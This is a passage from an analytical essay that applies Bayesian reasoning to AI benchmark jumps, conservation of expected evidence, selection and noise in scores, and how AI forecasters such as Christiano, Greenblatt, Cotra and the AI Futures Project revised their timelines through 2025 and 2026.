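This matters for benchmark jumps because a vivid demonstration can shift people's beliefs even when it tells them nothing new. Carlsmith describes reading a 2023 paper in which 25 AI-controlled characters in a small simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that he was living in a simulation too. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such experiments were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. He concluded that his intuitions hadn't taken into account what he already knew.

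His remedy is to imagine the result beforehand and take the likely reaction into account now. Suppose someone who gives acceleration a 20% probability realises that a jump would raise their estimate to 60%, and thinks a jump is 50% likely. Their expected future estimate is then at least half of 60%, or 30%, which is inconsistent with a present estimate of 20%. They should either raise their present estimate or decide that 60% would be an overreaction, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

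*Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* discusses an extreme case. If almost anything a person could learn would push their belief the same way, the belief should generally move now. One commenter gives the example of people who plan a project as though there will be no setbacks, even though they know that some setback is likely and any particular one would make them expect a later finish. Another commenter adds the necessary qualification that a belief can stay where it is if the rare facts on the other side would move it far enough to compensate.

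### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds for any hypothesis and any result, so it can't be used to work out which results favour acceleration. That depends on the likelihoods, which were assumed in the worked example. With other assumptions, a jump could count against acceleration. For example, someone might think that narrow jumps come mainly from companies training for particular tests, and that companies would do less of this if general methods were improving quickly. If that person gave a jump a 20% chance under acceleration and a 30% chance otherwise, a jump would lower their probability of acceleration from 20% to about 14%, and no jump would raise it to about 22%. The average of the two, weighted by the chance of each outcome, would still be 20%.

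This exposes a gap in the argument that flat scores count against acceleration and a jump must therefore count in favour. Some result other than flat scores has to count in favour, but there are several to choose from. Suppose the year can go in one of three ways, and someone at 20% judges them as follows:

| Result | Chance if AI is accelerating | Chance if it isn't | Belief in acceleration afterwards |
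| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat scores everywhere | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Faster gains across many tests | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| A jump on one test, ordinary gains elsewhere | 30% | 30% | 20% |

This person lowers their estimate after disappointing results and raises it after good ones, as the theorem requires, but a jump on a single test doesn't change it. Someone else might agree about the first column of chances but think that, without acceleration, flat scores have a 60% chance and a jump on one test only a 10% chance. The same jump would raise that person's estimate from 20% to about 43%. Both people would be consistent, and we could judge whose figures were better only from facts about how AI progress works.

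The likelihoods must also describe what people actually observe, which is usually an announcement. Companies choose which scores to publicise, much as an advocate chooses which arguments to present. Demski came to see that ignoring a one-sided case throws away information. It's better to estimate how strong the case would look anyway, given how selective the advocate is, and then respond to the difference. A stronger case than expected should raise one's belief, and a weaker one should lower it even if every argument in it is favourable. A company's most impressive result of the year should therefore be compared with the most impressive result it would probably have had to show under steady progress. A result that falls short of that is evidence against acceleration, even if the score is a record.

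## The objection that any improvement would count

The main objection to treating a benchmark jump as a sign of acceleration is that people on both sides of the argument expect new AI models to improve on earlier ones, as they have for years. If doing better than its predecessors were enough to show that AI was speeding up, every successful model would have shown it, including those released while progress was running at its ordinary pace. We can't tell whether AI is accelerating from an improvement we would see either way.

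Someone who starts out 20% sure that progress is accelerating, and treats each improved model as 2 to 1 evidence for acceleration, will be more than 99% sure after nine models, even if progress is steady.

People raised the objection about game-playing programs before AlphaGo Zero existed. In *[Link] AlphaGo*, a forum thread about the original AlphaGo, a commenter argued that going from superhuman vision to superhuman Go suggested that superhuman performance at everything was getting near. The thread also contained the objection that this argument proves too much, because it fits checkers, chess and earlier Go programs equally well. Hanson later made a similar reply, that AlphaGo Zero was one more tool. The objection defeats an argument that rests only on a program's victory. But the commenter also argued that the brain uses the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, and that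 reason didn't apply to the old checkers and chess programs, which had little in common with vision systems.

Carlsmith says that when a new model is better than the last one, many people who weren't worried about AI become much more worried, even if they had expected the improvement. In one of his examples, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart" and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 42%. If the model does turn out to be scary smart, that person should raise their estimate only to 50%.

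### Dramatic events that were already expected

Scott Alexander's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) argues that people should generally change their views little after a dramatic event. His main example is whether Covid escaped from a laboratory. Before the pandemic, he says, a sensible person would already have thought that dangerous research had perhaps a 20% chance per decade of causing a pandemic. Proof that it had happened once would add one data point. Anyone who would ban the research if the risk were slightly higher should probably have wanted to ban it already.

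He says the same of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Small terrorist attacks happened every few years and large ones every decade or so, and someone extending that pattern might have expected an enormous one about every 50 years. They could have decided in advance how much to spend on preventing it, and kept to that figure after the attack. He thinks the United States instead went from ignoring the threat to seeing terrorists everywhere, and then invaded Iraq.

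Alexander also describes overcorrection in the effective altruism movement, to which he belongs. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, people urged the movement to denounce deceptive chief executives without waiting for proof. After OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman, people told the movement never to accuse a chief executive without proof. Announcing an intelligence explosion after each impressive model and a dead end after each dull one is the same mistake.

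But the arithmetic in the essay supports this advice less than it first seems to. Alexander imagines being evenly split between a theory that leaks are common, with a 33% chance of a leaked pandemic each decade, and a theory that they are rare, with a 10% chance. One confirmed leak raises his forecast for the next decade only from about 21% to 27.5%, though it moves him from even odds to about 3 to 1 that leaks are common, which is a large change.

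The same figures could describe benchmark jumps. Suppose someone thinks acceleration and steady progress are equally likely, and expects a jump in 33% of years under acceleration and 10% under steady progress. After a jump, they should raise their probability of acceleration from 50% to about 77%, but their probability of another jump next year should rise only slightly. Alexander's advice to react little applies to estimating how often jumps happen. The dispute about self-improvement is mostly over which theory is true, and even a partly expected event can change someone's view of that a lot.

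Alexander allows several exceptions. Some events are so improbable on a person's current view that a single case should change it. He also says that an investigation can reveal a flaw in the old model, for example by showing that a new group has taken up terrorism and is likely to continue. Similarly, a benchmark jump might matter less than what people learn about its cause. If they found that AI agents had invented the training method behind it, they would have a reason beyond the score itself to expect more such gains.

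### A model of the size of gains

To judge how far the objection applies, we need to measure how large each improvement is. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. By that measure, chess programs had a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years.

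Suppose we compare today's best model with the best one six months ago. If progress has been steady, we should expect a gain equal to 6 months of past progress. If the pace has doubled, we should expect 12. To allow for uncertainty, suppose the possible gains in each case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 months. About two-thirds of gains would then fall between 3 and 9 months under steady progress, and between 9 and 15 under acceleration.

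The likelihood ratio for any gain is the height of the acceleration curve at that point divided by the height of the steady-progress curve. A bell curve's height is proportional to

e^(−(gain − predicted gain)² / (2 × standard deviation²))

A gain of 12 months is at the peak of the acceleration curve. It is two standard deviations above the steady-progress prediction, where the steady-progress curve is at 13.5% of its peak height. Dividing 100% by 13.5% gives a ratio of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of acceleration.

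A gain of 8 months is larger than steady progress predicts, but it still counts against acceleration by about 2 to 1, because the acceleration curve is at 41% of its peak there and the steady-progress curve is at 80%. The curves cross at 9 months, halfway between the two predictions, so a gain of that size favours neither. The table shows how each result would change the beliefs of someone who gave acceleration a 20% chance beforehand.

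| Gain over six months | Evidence about acceleration | Belief in acceleration afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months of past progress | 7.4 to 1 against | 3% |
| 8 months | 2 to 1 against | 11% |
| 9 months | Neutral | 20% |
| 10 months | 2 to 1 in favour | 33% |
| 12 months | 7.4 to 1 in favour | 65% |

The objection is right if we know only that the new AI model is better. In this statistical model, the chance of some gain is 97.7% under steady progress and nearly 100% under acceleration. Learning that there was a gain therefore favours acceleration by about 1.02 to 1, which would raise a 20% probability of acceleration to 20.4%. But the size of the gain can be much stronger evidence. Someone who ignores a 12-month gain because they think AI always improves is ignoring evidence that favours acceleration by more than 7 to 1.

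A gain that beats a forecast isn't always evidence of acceleration either. A person who gives acceleration a 20% chance should expect an average gain of 7.2 months (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12). A gain of 8 months beats both this forecast and the steady-progress forecast of 6, but it should make them more doubtful of acceleration, because 8 is closer to 6 than to the 12 expected under acceleration.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a real case of this. It uses the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. The horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 it was doubling about every 135 days. The forecaster had thought even faster progress plausible, with models succeeding half the time on eight-hour tasks by then,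 and that hadn't happened. The forecaster's probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to about 15%. A fall of that size corresponds to evidence of nearly 2 to 1 against the claim, similar to the evidence from a gain of 8 months in the model.

The same forecaster took the year's progress as evidence that AI wasn't about to level off. This complicates the objection, because an ordinary improvement is informative to people who think a stall is a serious possibility. The model can include a stall hypothesis that predicts no gain, again with a standard deviation of 3 months. If someone gives the stall 40%, steady progress 40% and acceleration 20%, a gain of 9 months nearly rules out the stall but is neutral between the other two hypotheses. They share the probability the stall loses, which raises acceleration to about 33%. Someone who expected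 a stall should therefore change their mind more after a good AI model than someone who expected steady progress.

On-trend results can also make a forecast milestone more likely without any acceleration. If a milestone needs three successful models in a row and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance of reaching it is 51%. After the first success, it rises to 64%.

### Noise, lumps and selective attention

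The ratio of 7.4 depends on how precisely each hypothesis predicts the gain. If the standard deviation were 6 months, about two-thirds of gains under steady progress would fall between 0 and 12 months, and a gain of 12 months would favour acceleration by only about 1.6 to 1. Someone who gave acceleration a 20% chance would then raise that to 29%, rather than to 65% as with the more precise measure.

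Noise of this size is plausible, since a change of harness alone transformed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Converting scores into months of progress adds more uncertainty, especially on a test that earlier models failed. At the pace of the previous four years, o3's jump on ARC-AGI-1 would represent more than 56 years of progress, but hardly anyone thinks that AI as a whole advanced by half a century in 2024. When the old trend is almost flat, nearly any gain converts into a very long time, so the conversion gives sensible figures only for measures on which earlier models also made visible progress.

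More measurements can remove some of the noise. If four tests have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 6 months, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 3 months. An average gain of 12 months would again favour acceleration by 7.4 to 1. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the tests share, such as those that arise when a company has trained its model especially hard on a type of problem that all four contain.

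Progress may also be uneven, even if its long-run rate never changes. Suppose that under steady progress, one period in five brings a gain drawn from the acceleration curve, while the other four bring ordinary gains. The steady-progress curve at 12 months is then about 31% of the acceleration curve's height (0.8 × 13.5% + 0.2 × 100%), up from 13.5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 7.4 to about 3.2, so someone who initially gave acceleration a 20% probability would raise it to 45%.

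Lumps also limit what a bigger result can show. A gain of 15 months would favour acceleration by 55 to 1 if there were no lumps, but with lumps no single gain could favour it by more than 5 to 1, because steady progress would produce a gain of any size at least a fifth as often as accelerating progress would. A second gain of 12 months in the next period would raise the combined ratio to about 10 to 1, since two independent lumps in a row would be rare. Lumps have many precedents. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) lists ten technological advances that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

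The model so far applies to a benchmark chosen before anyone saw its score. In practice, many benchmarks are in use at any time, and the one that jumps makes the news. Suppose there are 20 independent benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of a jump this year under steady progress and a 15% chance under acceleration. A jump on a benchmark chosen in advance would favour acceleration by 3 to 1. But the chance that at least one of the 20 jumps is 64% under steady progress (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 96% under acceleration (1 − 0.85²⁰), so the news that some benchmark jumped favours acceleration by only 1.5 to 1.

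Counting the other 19 benchmarks can even reverse the conclusion. The chance of exactly one jump among the 20 is 38% under steady progress but only 14% under acceleration, which should usually produce more. A single jump in the whole list is therefore evidence against acceleration, by nearly 3 to 1. Real benchmarks overlap, which weakens this effect. If all 20 measured the same thing, they would jump together, and the ratio would again be 3 to 1 in favour of acceleration.

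Selection also inflates the gains people hear about. If someone measures 20 independent gains under steady progress, with an average of 6 months and a standard deviation of 3, the largest will average about 11.6 months. Reporting only that gain makes steady progress look almost exactly like acceleration.

It is less clear how much companies add to this by choosing which scores to publicise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of strategic reporting and of training for particular tests by comparing estimates of models' abilities from nine benchmarks that companies had optimised for with estimates from ten that they had not. It found no statistically significant evidence of either, but with so few benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Even if every company published every score, journalists and readers would still pay most attention to the largest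 gains.

Looking at several measures together is a partial remedy. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines four measures of ability and reports strong evidence of acceleration on three. It reports none on the fourth, a coding test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Someone who saw only one of the four measures could have reached either conclusion. The three that accelerated are also concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted, so they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

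### How people react to weak and strong evidence

The objection assumes that people make too much of improvements. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people do make too much of weak evidence, but too little of strong evidence. In the simplest part of the experiment, 500 people judged which of two equally likely possibilities was true after receiving a signal of known reliability. The researchers compared these judgments with the answers Bayes' rule gives at 16 levels of reliability.

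People overreacted to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time (a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 to 1) and underreacted to more reliable ones. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The ratios for the selected and noisy jumps, 1.5 and 1.6, are below 1.8, so people will probably overreact to such results. The formula the researchers fitted to their data implies that people would treat evidence of 7.4 to 1 as only about 4.4 to 1.

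Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in sports betting and US stock market options, where people had money at stake. Prices moved too much when the outcome was distant and news revealed little about it, and too little when the outcome was near. Whether AI will improve itself is also a distant outcome, so daily news about models may move opinion too much. Participants in the experiment also paid too little attention to how many signals they had received. Someone who did the same with benchmarks would overreact to one striking score and underreact to a run of strong results.

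### Naming the result in advance

A fair test requires each side to name, before the scores come in, a result that would count against its view. The two sides could agree on a measure and a date six months away, and use 9 months of past progress as the dividing line. Under the original model, the chance of a gain above that line is 84% if AI is accelerating and 16% if it isn't. A larger gain would favour acceleration by about 5.3 to 1, and a smaller one would count against it just as strongly. Someone who gave acceleration a 20% chance would move to 57% after a larger gain or 4.5% after a smaller one. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 20%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

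The two sides would also need to agree on the harness and on how to convert scores into months, since either choice could move a result across the threshold. They could reduce selection bias by agreeing on a full list of benchmarks. With the 20 independent benchmarks from the earlier example, three or more jumps would favour acceleration by nearly 8 to 1, and two or fewer would count against it by a little over 2 to 1.

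Some people on each side would find it hard to name a benchmark result that would count against their view. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion will arrive without warning may expect ordinary scores until it starts. If they expect the same scores as someone who believes in steady progress, they shouldn't cite a jump this year as evidence for their view. A sceptic who answers every large gain by saying that AI always improves has a similar problem. They must either say how large a gain would be consistent with steady progress or admit that they can't predict scores from their view.

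## What forecasters expected, and how they changed their minds

A few people stated their forecasts before the results came in, so we can check whether they revised in both directions and how much a single result changed their forecasts.

### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Yudkowsky debated the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano expected gradual progress in any field where many people were working hard, while Yudkowsky thought large leaps were quite possible. They struggled to find an event on which their predictions differed, but eventually settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

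Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reported on 19 July 2025 that an experimental OpenAI model had reached gold level. According to the company's statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access.

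Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally should have favoured Yudkowsky 2 to 1 after the win. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano by about 1.1 to 1 (92% divided by 84%). Christiano counted this in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit, and Christiano about an eighth of a bit. At these odds, about eight losses for Yudkowsky would cancel one win, so if he had won only one of ten independent bets of this kind, the record would slightly favour Christiano.

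Christiano had made a similar point in the original debate (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). A new program called EfficientZero had learned Atari games from far less play than its predecessors, and Yudkowsky suggested that this might refute Christiano's view. Christiano replied that sample efficiency on those games had perhaps improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so a fourfold gain from EfficientZero was not very surprising. He added that Yudkowsky couldn't gain much by citing isolated events that Christiano had thought 10% likely. Yudkowsky would have to assign such events a probability above 10% in advance, and accept the losses whenever progress turned out to be ordinary.

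The factor of two also depends on which of Christiano's forecasts we use. On the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he says he first gave a forecast of under 4%, before he had looked at real problems and medal cutoffs. Using 4% would make the ratio 4 to 1. He raised his forecast because solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold, and some problems that are hard for people are easy for machines. One commenter, who had been on the jury of a similar contest, thought a dedicated program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems while being nowhere near able to solve the hardest one. A gold won that way would have been weak evidence about AI in general. OpenAI used a language model, and the company said it hadn't used a narrow method built for the task, so the result was more informative than the terms of the forecast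 required.

Christiano also wrote that a gold would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt rise to vastly superhuman AI, from 30% to 50%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, conservation of expected evidence implies that four contests without one should have lowered his 30% to about 28%. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and didn't think it covered everything he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had received little investment, so a leap there wouldn't contradict his view that crowded fields advance gradually.

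Others had been less sceptical than Christiano or Yudkowsky. Christiano guessed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and one early trader bet the market down from 58% to 40%. The gold result favoured a 40% forecast over Yudkowsky's by 2.5 to 1 and over Christiano's by 5 to 1. When a reader objected that observers shouldn't double their trust in Yudkowsky over one question, Christiano largely agreed, because he and Yudkowsky had each thought about it for only a few hours. By the time of the gold result, another reader had lost track of which views of the world had led the two to disagree.

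### Revisions toward slower progress

A month after the Olympiad result, following the release of GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lowered his probability that AI would fully automate its own development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. In a Redwood Research essay, he explains that companies had greatly scaled up one kind of training without producing any very large jumps, which made the fastest paths seem less likely. But progress had also continued at or above its earlier pace, so an early stall seemed less likely too. For the later date, these two kinds of evidence nearly cancelled out.

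The forecaster had compared a year of progress, of which GPT-5 was the latest part, with his expectation that it might be much faster. A reader asked whether he was making too much of one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That would be a good objection if he had relied on GPT-5 alone. The public seems to have reacted more to the single model. Wiblin (2026) writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that GPT-5 was on the existing trend, yet people regarded it as a massive flop.

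A larger revision followed in December 2025, and most of it had little to do with any test result. In April, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The group's new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old model had.

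With Lifland's settings, the difference was about five years. About two of those years came from assuming that AI tools speed up research less before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored that improvements get harder to find, and it contained a bug. Projecting slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and including the computing power needed for experiments added about another. Revised parameters accounted for the remaining year, including 0.6 years because time horizons had grown more slowly than the old model assumed. Those 0.6 years were the only part of the difference that the forecasters tied directly to newly measured AI performance.

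Newspapers reported the change as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says the group was never confident in that year, and that reporters compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one. The two can be far apart, because someone may think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put half the probability after 2030.

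### Revisions toward faster progress

Opinion was already changing when these longer forecasts appeared. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", but two months later he described them as "alien tools" that were transforming his profession. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI, prepared an episode on why forecasts were getting longer, but they had begun to shorten again by the time he released it.

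Greenblatt's second revision, mostly in February 2026, reversed his first. Redwood Research's later essay gives his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 as a little under 30%, or about 26% on a strict definition. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten his expectations, but he considered this weak evidence because some models will be bigger steps than others. He gave more weight to Opus 4.6, which beat his expectations again. This fits the earlier example of uneven progress, in which a second large gain in a row greatly strengthened the case for acceleration.

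He also drew on his own experiments, in which AI agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of human work on two huge software projects whose results were easy to check. He had expected the time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, and he now put it at about twenty times. He noted contrary evidence too, including the agents' poor judgement, which was improving more slowly than their other skills.

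His fall from 25% to 15% corresponds to evidence of 1.9 to 1 against early automation, and his rise from 15% to 26% to evidence of 2 to 1 in favour. The two changes, made in just over a year, almost cancelled out.

Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR, also raised her forecast after Opus 4.6. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours at a 50% success rate, she forecast a median of 24 hours for the best model at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth seemed to have sped up recently. Within weeks METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By 5 March she expected more than 100 hours by December (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

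The measurement alone can't justify so large a revision, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, from roughly the previous model's time horizon to well past the range she had expected for December. The assumed pace of growth matters more. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 5.7 in ten months, so even a true value of 5.3 hours in February would reach 30 hours by December, more than her original median. If it doubles every seven months, as it did before mid-2024, 5.3 hours would reach only 14 hours.

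Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally either. She gave more weight to Opus 4.6 having solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and to projects outside the test, such as a C compiler that AI agents had written. But her new forecast may be impossible to check. Wiblin reported in July that the best models had effectively reached the top of METR's scale, so it could no longer measure how good they were.

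The AI Futures Project revised its dates three times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2 April 2026) brought forward the estimates for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that new models and an updated METR test suggested that time horizons were doubling about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate, rather than every five and a half.

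Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total revision. The group nevertheless presented the revision mainly as a response to the trend.

In December he had already written that he would move his forecast earlier if benchmark trends kept up their pace, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He would also treat revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for later ones. By April the fast benchmark trend had continued, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year.

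On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they were more confident in them because they had found better forecasting methods. Their preferred method now used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, instead of time horizons. It assumed that the excess of this uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that engineers were working at twice their unaided speed, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. This gives a date in the spring of 2028, close to what time horizons and revenue implied.

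Less than three months later, on 10 November, the group changed its forecast much more. The biggest single reason, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

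Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4% under the August model. A surprise of that size can justify a large revision, but METR's figure was an estimate that could be wrong. If METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time when it was real and 5% of the time when it wasn't, someone who started at 4% should rise to about 33%. One of the group's methods keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's figure, which treats the estimate as a fact. But the forecasters also had other evidence, and they suspected that their August model had been wrong, in which case 4% was too low a starting point.

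*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who revised their views after METR's assessment, among them the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Christiano, who now thinks that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Many sceptics didn't change their minds. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were reacting too quickly (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). He argues that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time often expect the main obstacles to come after AI has automated AI research, for example in collecting data from other fields. METR's evidence has no bearing on those obstacles, so it gives these people little reason to change their view of that later step.

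### Surprise and calibration

Individual scores prompted several of these changes, but the forecasters usually relied on more than the score. Greenblatt's first revision and the AI Futures Project's April update relied mainly on trends. The group's largest change in 2026 followed evidence about what was causing progress. If the question is self-improvement, it is reasonable to give single scores the least weight and evidence about causes the most, because a high score has many possible explanations and far fewer of them involve AI doing the research.

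Social influence played a part as well. Lifland recalls that his median date for AGI, here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work, fell from 2038 to 2035 in 2024. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. The AI Futures Project has published both men's medians over the years, some of them reconstructed from other forecasts:

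| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Both men moved their dates earlier for years, then later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Revisions to the probability of a fixed claim, such as AGI by 2030, shouldn't be predictable, but revisions to a median date can be, so the long first run doesn't necessarily break that rule. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2060, which makes their median 2060. If they are about to learn which date is right, their median may move thirty years earlier but can't move later.

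In December 2025, Kokotajlo said that some private information pointed to earlier dates and that he expected his next revision to go that way. This is harder to excuse because, by conservation of expected evidence, he should already have raised his probability of early AGI, unless he also saw a small chance that it would fall a lot, which he didn't mention.

The word "again" in Cotra's title raises the question of whether repeated surprise in one direction shows poor calibration, meaning that a forecaster's probabilities do not match how often the events happen. Cotra gave a 20% chance to a year-end time horizon above 40 hours. If the true figure turns out to exceed 100 hours, that one miss would be unremarkable. Two such misses in a row would have a 4% chance if the forecasts were independent, which would be a reason to suspect that her ranges were too narrow or too low.

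But forecasts of the same trend are seldom independent. Someone who assumes a doubling time of seven months when the real one is four will make forecasts that are all too low, and ten such misses may reflect a single mistake. The mistake is more serious if the forecaster sees the misses and keeps the assumption. Cotra had already raised her January forecast above the long-run trend, and she raised it again when it still seemed too low.

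Whether progress seems surprisingly fast or slow also depends on the forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured quantities were advancing in 2025 at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted, an estimate they raised to about 75% when more data had come in by July 2026. So the same models could disappoint someone who had expected events to follow AI 2027 and still exceed the expectations of someone who had extrapolated the older trend.

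Experts outside the AI Futures Project have given much later dates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the median date for AGI in a 2023 survey of AI academics was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether the survey gave a year and asked for the chance of reaching a milestone by then, or gave a chance and asked for the year. But combined forecasts from two prediction sites gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

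The gap between 2047 and 2116 is larger than any of Kokotajlo's or Lifland's revisions, so the wording of the question can matter more than the evidence that changed their forecasts. A forecaster with a distant median can also see a considerable chance of an early arrival. When Lifland's median was 2060, he gave more than a 10% chance to AI transforming the world by 2036.

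## Whether the ability jumped or only the score

Forecasters had a technical reason to give single scores little weight. The same gain in ability can add one percentage point near the bottom of a benchmark's scale and twenty in the middle. Scores can also rise because the software around the model improves or because engineers concentrate on one test. All of this probably affected GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, though the score also seems to reflect a real gain in ability.

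### Steady growth and sudden scores

A common way to relate ability to test scores is the logistic formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and e is a constant of about 2.72. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose the best available model's ability starts 4.6 units below the test's difficulty and rises by 0.85 units every month.

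| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | −4.60 | 1% |
| 1 | −3.75 | 2% |
| 2 | −2.90 | 5% |
| 3 | −2.05 | 11% |
| 4 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 5 | −0.35 | 41% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 62% |

Ability grows by the same amount each month, but the score gains about one point in the first month and 21 in the last. The acceleration looks even sharper if companies release models only occasionally. Someone who checked only at the start, after two months and after six months would see scores of 1%, 5% and 62%.

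The formula also works in reverse. Dividing the score by the failure rate gives the odds of success, and the natural logarithm of those odds is ability minus difficulty. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99 and grow by the same factor, about 2.3, every month through the sixth, when they reach roughly 5 to 3.

This assumes that all the tasks are about equally difficult. Scores rise more gradually on a test that mixes easy and hard tasks. A test of similar tasks that every current model fails will probably show a jump eventually, even if progress is steady. Before the jump, we can learn little from its scores about how close the models are to solving the tasks. On a test of 100 tasks, a model 4.6 units below the tasks' difficulty should solve about one on average, and a model 6.9 units below should solve about 0.1, so both may well score zero.

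Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. If all 20 steps of a task must succeed and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete 1% of such tasks. At 85% per step it completes 4%, at 90% it completes 12%, and at 95% it completes 36%. Each gain of five points in reliability roughly triples the score.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about this effect before. In 2022 a group from Google and other institutions described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that many of these sudden gains came from the choice of metric.

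In one test, the three researchers gave GPT-3 models arithmetic problems. When a model got credit only if its whole answer was right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead, the same models improved smoothly with size. By asking more questions, they also found that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic got a few answers right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

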